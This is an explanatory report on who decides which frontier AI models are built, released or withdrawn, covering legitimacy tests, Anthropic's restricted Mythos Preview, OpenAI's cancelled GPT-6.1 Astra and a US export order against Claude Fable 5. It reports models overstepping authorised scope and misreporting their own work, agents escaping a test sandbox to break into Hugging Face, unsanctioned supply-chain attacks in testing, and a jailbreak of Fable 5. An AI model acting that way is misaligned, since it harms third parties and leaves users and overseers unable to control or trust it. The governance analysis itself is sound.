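# Who decides which AI models are built and released

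## The decisions, the deciders and the standards for judging them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the best-known ones. Industry as a whole produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to a Stanford University index cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). The companies that train models, known as developers, share power over them with governments, which can demand tests or order a model off the market, and with customers, who can decline to buy. Models can also affect people who have never used a chatbot, such as those who live beside a data centre that runs one or apply for a loan that a model helps to assess.

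*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) traces the internet to ARPANET, a US Defense Department project that sent its first message in 1969. For two decades, federal agencies defined the protocols and publicly funded universities built the technical foundations, so the private firms that entered in the 1990s worked on top of a layer the state had designed. With large language models, by contrast, private firms built the bottom layer themselves, with their own capital and for commercial ends. These companies had been making decisions about the models for years before governments asked who should make them.

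### From training to retirement

A model's life is a chain of decisions, and a different party can hold the power at each step.

The first decision is whether to train a model. A developer's managers make it, but they need money, chips and electricity, and whoever supplies these can refuse. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to 517 billion US dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale has a strong reason to finish its models and sell them. Local people also have a stake in the decision. According to the International Energy Agency, data centres' electricity demand rose 17 per cent worldwide in 2025, against 3 per cent for electricity overall. Daly argues that residents should have a say when a company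 proposes to build a data centre near them. A local authority that refuses permission may delay a training run, but it cannot choose which model the data centre would have served.

Once training ends, the developer's staff can use the model inside the company, whether or not the company later releases it. The developer decides on this internal use almost alone, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has likewise called for "greater visibility into internal deployments" and mandatory incident reporting.

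Release means making the model available outside the company. The developer normally decides when to do this, unless a law gives a government or an outside body the right to test the model first or to refuse its release. Even then, others may have settled most of the matter before that right is used. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, after earlier ones such as which training environments the company filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. An outside reviewer who sees only the finished model misses all of these earlier decisions.

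In a restricted release, the developer supplies the model only to chosen customers, who then make their own decisions, such as whether a hospital uses the model in patient care. Even governments with no influence over training can influence these decisions, since, as Kim points out, they can set the conditions for using AI in public services and critical infrastructure.

A developer may go further and publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own or its partners' computers and sells access, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source AI, where the developer also publishes the training data and code so that others could build a similar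 model. After publishing the weights, the developer no longer decides alone who offers or changes the model, and it cannot recall the copies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers. Users can also adapt the model on their own hardware.

Retirement, the last step, also depends on whether a model's weights are open. A developer can switch off a closed model at any time, and its users must then move to another. A government with withdrawal power, the legal authority to have a model taken off the market after release, can force the same result. Neither can fully retire an open-weight model, because people who have copies can keep running them.

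### Four parties and their grounds

Developers claim the right to decide because they paid for the model, built it, and have tested it more than anyone else. But Kim notes that the firms do not fully understand what their systems can do, and that they scale the models up and observe what emerges. Developers also profit from selling their models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, accepts that many safety concerns in the industry are sincere, but sees a conflict of interest when companies that face cheaper rivals help write the rules that would bind those rivals.

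Some heads of these companies reject the idea that they should decide alone. Fortune (2025) reported that when a CBS interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2026) reported that he has since said a few people rose to the top of the industry partly by chance. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI laboratories. These statements do not transfer any decision-making power to others. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that it is unclear how such democratic decisions would work in practice while AI companies spend millions on political lobbying.

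A government's claim to decide rests on legal authority. Its officials act under laws that, at least in a democracy, citizens make through their representatives. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law is distinguished by its claim to be "authored by the political community", and that this authorship has to be credible and not ceremonial. Google and the European Union have both declared that AI should not reinforce biases, but *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that, from a democratic standpoint, it may still matter a great deal which of them adopts such a rule and by what authority. In practice, governments are limited because their laws stop at the border. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments also depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and sometimes for investment and tax revenue.

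Consumers and other buyers appeal to free choice. On this view, an adult who wants a model and a company willing to sell it need no one's permission, and a bad model disappears without an official's help if enough customers leave. Open weights strengthen the argument, because a buyer who dislikes every subscription service can run a model independently. The buyer gives up less by doing so than before. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by little more than four months. Daly objects that a person can have wide freedom to choose among the options on a screen but no influence over which options appear there. Large institutional buyers can bargain over terms, while individual subscribers can mostly just stay or leave.

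The public, a wider group than voters or users, also has a claim to a say because AI affects it. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for the principle that decisions affecting the public should include input from those they affect, and gives loans, political content and university admissions as areas where AI already has such effects. It is hard to say who belongs to this public. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that who is affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it. Because the principle includes everyone, it gives no particular person a place in the decision, which is one reason governments and companies so often speak in the public's name.

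### Three tests of legitimacy

These grounds conflict, and none of the four parties can settle the conflict by repeating its own, so a standard has to come from elsewhere. Legitimacy gives the people affected by a decision reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a dispute over where legitimacy comes from. Some philosophers look mainly to the procedure behind a decision, while others hold that legitimacy depends at least partly on the values the decision realises.

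Scholars of the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy, each of which gives a test for a decision about an AI model. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems effectively. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens inside the institutions between input and output. She links input to government by and of the people and output to government for the people, following Abraham Lincoln's formula for democracy, and adds government with the people for throughput.

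- **Voice** (input): who had a say in the decision, directly or through representatives?
- **Procedure** (throughput): did the decision follow rules that people knew beforehand, did the deciders give reasons and answer for them, and could anyone appeal?
- **Result** (output): did the decision turn out well for the people it affected?

An interest-rate decision by the European Central Bank can do badly on one test and well on another. Citizens of the euro area do not vote on the rate or elect the officials who set it, so the decision does badly on voice. If inflation then settles at the level set by the bank's mandate, the decision does well on result. Schmidt's survey of the field lists the bank among the institutions whose legitimacy scholars tie mostly to performance. A developer that withholds a dangerous model on its own initiative could make a similar defence, though it would lack the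 bank's public mandate.

Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, warn that judging AI governance by its outcomes alone risks overlooking procedure. Outcomes are also hard to use as a standard because they become known late and people disagree about them. In 2019, for example, OpenAI at first held back the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it was unsure how releasing them would affect society. Altman now calls this worry misplaced, but he also credits the episode with teaching the company to release models in stages. Nobody could have confidently judged the decision by its outcome at the time, but people could have asked who took part in it and whether anyone outside the company could challenge it.

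A company can appear to give the public a voice by consulting thousands of people, yet still choose the questions, keep awkward subjects off the agenda and decide which answers count. Cohen and Suzor found that real opportunities for the public to take part in commercial AI development remained scarce. They put more weight on the ability to contest a decision than on having a voice. To contest a decision, people need the means to organise, information that does not come from the decider, and a separation of powers so that the decider does not also judge the complaint. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a complaint must be able to change something. A company that explains itself fully but faces no possible correction or sanction is not accountable.

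The tests also apply to bodies far removed from release decisions. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) applies two of them, voice and procedure, to the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that connects AI models to outside tools, and to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees it. On voice, the paper credits the protocol for letting anybody contribute but faults the foundation for capping the number of its top-tier members and restricting representation on its board. On procedure, it credits the standard's open development but faults the scarcity of ways to hold the standard's leaders to account. The paper also repeats Schmidt's warning that poor procedure can discredit both the participation that preceded it and the results that follow.

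### Before release and after it

Rules that apply before release differ in kind from powers that a government uses afterwards. The strictest pre-release rule is licensing, under which a developer may not train or release a model without official permission. Pre-release review is milder. A government or outside body tests the model first, and may or may not have the power to refuse its release. A developer can also have a duty to test a model without needing permission to release it. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, includes testing before deployment but has no authorisation step.

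Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. Kim finds a precedent in the 1990s, when governments decided which genetically modified organisms could enter the food system and who had to show beforehand that they were safe. Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a similar system for AI in November 2026. Companies would submit evidence of a model's benefits and harms to an international authority, modeled on drug regulators, before selling it. Such a system would make people wait longer for useful models, and its value depends on whether tests can predict what millions of users will do.

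A withdrawal power shifts the burden to the government, which has to find grounds to stop a model already in use. The government can draw on evidence from real use that laboratory tests can't supply, but by then customers have built the model into their work, and a sudden stop harms them as well as the developer. The power also fails when a decision is irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that meaningful control over such decisions exists only beforehand, and publishing weights is the clearest example. OpenAI could correct its caution over GPT-2 by publishing the weights later, but a developer that published weights too soon could not withdraw them.

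A government could make its power to act after release less arbitrary by writing down, before any emergency, what would justify withdrawing a model and how the developer might appeal. Stock exchanges similarly decide in advance how far prices must move before trading halts, so nobody has to invent the rule during a panic. Written rules would help the power do better on the procedure test without requiring a licence for every model.

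### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Much of the difficulty comes from an equilibrium, a settled pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone. When the front rows of a stadium stand, everyone behind them has to stand to see, even though they would all be more comfortable seated. An equilibrium can be useful, as when all drivers keep to the same side of the road, but people can also be stuck in one they dislike. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI developers are in the same position as the spectators. Each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so each moves faster than any of them thinks wise. To leave such a pattern, the parties need an agreement they trust or a rule that binds them all.

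In 2026 the question of who decides which AI models are built and released became a practical one. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions moved no faster than before. Governments and developers then both used powers that had been largely hypothetical. A government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June, and news emerged in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra. That month, leaders of the largest laboratories also said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Arnold said that failures to contain AI agents had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". Public opinion had shifted as well, and on 21 November marchers in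 central London called for better AI safety. By then the political analyst Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), had described AI as one of the most politically charged issues in America, and one that almost nobody was governing.

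## Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra: developers hold models back

Twice in 2026, a leading developer built a model and then decided, without any government order, not to offer it to the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its instructions and gave unreliable accounts of its own work.

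### Who got Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos through a leaked draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft leaked through a misconfigured content management system and warned of coming models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic officially announced the model and Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploit them.

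Anthropic justified the restriction with its own test results. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.

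Outsiders could check these three examples because Anthropic had reported them and the maintainers had fixed them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that keeps the details secret now but lets Anthropic prove later that it knew them. It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before issued a model card for a model it was not selling commercially.

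Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered the participants up to 100 million US dollars in free use, after which they would pay 25 dollars per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and 125 dollars per million it produced. Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join, but the announcement described no such route for a bank, a hospital or a foreign government.

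Some of the organisations left out had strong claims to access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American banks and power plants from cyberattack. Two weeks after the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access, although other US agencies were using the model. CISA received access around June, but an official told Defense One (2026) that the White House's cyber office had still not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model. CPO Magazine reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to wait until June for a promise of access, while selected American and British organisations were already testing the model.

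Banks had a similar complaint. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the initial group, according to S&P Global. GARP, an association of risk managers, reported that the vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that British banks had still not worked out how to get access.

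On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each one had to meet the company's security requirements and have code that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

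A standard like that favours the makers of widely used software over the hospitals and small banks that run it. Those users benefit when a supplier repairs a flaw, but they cannot use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic accepted that the programme was too small. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, about 200 had been promised access.

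OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. Each company chose its own participants until the summer, but in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the participant lists now needed government approval. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, even for uses outside security. But when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it sold the model to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Daybreak as the way to get wider access with looser cyber safeguards.

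Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement. In October it opened a programme with three tiers of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer automatic blocks. Glasswing members moved into one of these tiers. Outsiders can now ask for access, but Anthropic still sets the conditions and judges the applications.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

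GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, inside ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, but on 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what a user had authorised and for telling the user accurately what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

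In tests, the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that this fault came with a reduction in what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some of those obstacles are limits its user set on purpose. Jain said the right balance was hard to find.

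OpenAI made little of the evidence public. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the *Journal*'s report did not name them. Press accounts also do not include the scores or identify who made the decision. Anthropic gave outsiders far more to examine, publishing 244 pages on Mythos Preview.

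OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but continued the line of models behind it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company planned to look for the cause of the problems and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It would train that model further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the behaviour the developer wants. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

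### How a test result becomes a decision

Several companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities or test results require safeguards, a delay or a halt. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a test result goes through five steps.

1. OpenAI sets thresholds in advance for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of more AI. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model is Critical in cyber if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.
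2. Staff test the model. They begin with automated tests and use slower methods, such as trials by experts, where the results call for a closer look.
3. The staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation.
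4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
5. A committee of the board can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt development at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

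OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model. In August its internal evaluations indicated that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level. On 7 August the company paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The controls included isolating the model from outside networks and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until the requirements were met, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten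 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

In a September post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical, and two days later it began the release. The rating had delayed Astra and made it more expensive to run, but had not stopped its release. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, with more monitoring and tighter filters, after rating it Critical in cyber and, for the first time in a public model, High in AI self-improvement.

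The framework's thresholds measure what a model is able to do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of whether it kept to its instructions and reported honestly. The public could therefore read a detailed procedure for the danger that OpenAI judged manageable, but had only Jain's word that a standard existed for the fault that stopped the release and that the model had missed it.

Developers can also change the procedure itself. In August, with Astra close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the document dated from 2023 and that the company was now approaching or crossing its limits. A rewrite can be sensible, since nobody in 2023 had tested a model like Astra. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026)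 explains that in established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses a particular danger. The paper finds that AI developers' emerging practices often fit poorly with established risk management. When a company revises its limits while a finished model awaits release, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is acting on new knowledge or loosening the limits so that it can release the model.

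### Decisions about use inside the company

Outsiders know even less about how developers decide to use a model internally. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it, and the public would have known nothing at that stage without the leak. OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is unclear from press accounts whether its staff could keep using the model, or who would have approved that.

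An unreleased model can still harm people outside the company. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test, which no rule on releases would have covered, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

OpenAI has begun to describe its internal rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. According to IT之家's Chinese-language summary, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can let a model reach the wider internet, workplace chat, and the company's code and internal infrastructure during internal deployment. At that stage, the company relies on the model's training, system-level protections and live monitoring.

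On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still writing the framework.

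In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, promising them "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements let the evaluators examine and publish but do not give them a veto. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will check, among other claims, the claim that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

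### The case for leaving the choice to developers

The developers' argument that they own their models is strongest when they withhold one. A company owes nobody a product, and customers who had hoped for GPT-6.1 Astra lost nothing that was theirs. The argument is weaker for Glasswing, where Anthropic was also deciding who could look for weaknesses in their own systems first. It does little to justify a release that endangers other people, just as owning a factory does not entitle someone to pollute a river.

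The expertise argument is strong. A regulator without access to Mythos Preview could not have discovered what the model would do to OpenBSD or Linux, whereas Anthropic could act on the finding before the model spread. OpenAI's tests also caught a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra that customers might have noticed only after an agent had done something they had not authorised.

Still, a developer's tests can give a partial picture. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none, and OpenAI presented Astra as its most aligned model. But Astra did worse than Sol when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested both in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra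 release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others will install) in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be right. The scenarios differed, the institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But a developer that tests for a repeat of its last accident can miss a different kind. The institute found the problem because OpenAI had given it access before the release. Developers can therefore share the necessary knowledge with others, and a law could require them to.

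The role of profit is harder to judge. OpenAI gave up a planned launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, which is difficult to explain if developers always put revenue first. However, a developer can hold a model back and still charge for access to it. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at about three times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-6.2 Astra, and offered it through the cloud services of three of its launch partners.

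Developers also don't hold models back for long. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new version may well have fixed its predecessor's faults, but outsiders can't check without knowing which two evaluations GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on. Competition also limits what one company's caution can achieve. Anthropic, which in February dropped its own pledge to pause, expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

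Developers answer mainly to their boards, investors and customers. The small bank outside Glasswing and the owner of a website that an agent attacks are none of these. They can complain and hope that a public official takes up their case. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. California sued the company in November, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Unlike a safety framework, a court can force a company to respond, but a lawsuit usually starts after the harm has occurred.

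### Developer or customer?

Businesses that use AI models also challenge the developers. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two views of who should have the last word once AI agents act inside organisations. "Frontier-provider sovereignty" gives special authority to the company that makes the model. "Action-centered deployer sovereignty" gives the final say over each important action to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences.

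Wang deliberately uses ordinary examples. In one, an agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm. The developer can train the model to be careful but does not know whether the firm is an approved recipient, or whether the account belongs to the firm or to one of its employees. The customer knows both, and a regulator will question the customer if the file reaches the wrong recipient. Wang calls the developer's position "authority without consequence".

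Defenders of the developer reply that customers cannot see everything that matters. A model may have abilities or failures that appear only under specialised tests, and thousands of businesses will vary in how carefully they supervise it. Wang accepts both points, but sees hidden dangers only as a reason for developers to disclose more and issue warnings, and uneven supervision only as a reason for minimum safeguards everywhere. Wang argues that neither measure would let a bank know whether a particular transfer has gone through its own chain of approval. Some buyers would happily leave the whole matter to the developer. Wang answers that they can outsource the tools but will still have to explain themselves when something goes wrong.

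GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior supports the developer's side better than any argument in the paper. A customer's approval matters only if the agent stops to ask for it and then reports truthfully what it did, and this model did neither reliably. Systems outside the model can enforce some limits and keep independent records. Wang proposes one that attaches the approval and the proof to each action, and acknowledges that being close to this design may bias the comparison. But a customer that relied on the model's own account could have formally had the final say without knowing what it was approving.

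The two sides hardly disagree about release. Wang leaves the decision to release a dangerous capability with the "provider / upstream authority", because the provider sees the evidence first, and would give the provider an emergency veto. The quoted phrase covers two different arrangements. Wang treats Dario Amodei's call for outside testing, with release blocked if a model falls short, as a leading statement of the provider's case. But if a government did the blocking, the provider would no longer make the final decision.

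Wang's first criterion for judging any arrangement is that those with authority should bear the consequences of using it. He applies it to the customer's file and concludes that it counts against the developer. The criterion also counts against the developer when applied to a release, because many of the people a cyberattack would hurt neither made nor bought the model, and the customer can't speak for them either.

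## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, a frontier model the public had been using for three days. Officials used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, because they had no law written for the purpose. Until then, these controls had affected AI mainly by limiting the sale of advanced chips. The government lifted the controls on the model within three weeks, before any court had ruled on whether it had the power to impose them.

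### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. It had spent the weeks before the release testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

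Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that worked on Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The policy researcher Andrew Reddie writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before it exported either model or gave any "foreign person" access to it, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. By midnight Anthropic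 had switched off both models for every customer, though its older models stayed available.

The two sides then talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Mythos 5 back online for a list of approved organisations but left Fable 5 offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

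### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's order restricted access to the models only for people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that people can open accounts with little more than an email address and disguise their location with ordinary software. Even if Anthropic had known every user's location, blocking foreign connections would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

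The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from accessing the model.

Mythos 5 is a different case because Anthropic knew every organisation that had it. Those organisations also employ foreign nationals, but Lutnick's second letter listed the approved organisations and exempted their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's. If the first letter had done the same, the organisations could have kept using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. Reddie remarks in passing that shutting down access may also serve a political purpose.

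### How one letter could stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations.

Under the deemed-export rule, a company can export something without sending it abroad. If an American firm shows controlled technical plans to a French engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to France. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lutnick's order could therefore reach foreign users inside the country.

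The department normally controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster with an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually in connection with particular buyers. The letter to Anthropic, however, applied to every foreign national.

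Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown says that what was already public about the models' offensive abilities provides some factual basis for that risk. But the firm calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented. The order applied equally to Canadians, although the risk concerned only a short list of countries.

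The other power is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". It sets out two stages:

1. Under subsection (a), the president leads several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, in identifying technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, whether controls would work, and how controls would affect development in the United States. The process must include a period in which the public can comment.
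2. Under subsection (b), the commerce secretary sets controls on the technology identified in this way. The secretary can begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

The statute therefore mentions letters like Lutnick's, which is the best textual argument in his favour, but it mentions them as a way to control technology that the government has already identified through a process with public comment. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. S&P Global reported that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to. He was contrasting such letters with licence applications, which other departments review. His answer does not settle whether subsection (a) required a review before the department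 could use section 4817.

According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A rule issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, would have controlled exports of some model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

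Even if the Commerce Department could control Fable 5, it had to show that letting someone use the model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but the weights never leave those servers.

The strongest argument against the department comes from its own rules. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.15, a company releases technology when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or code. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release.

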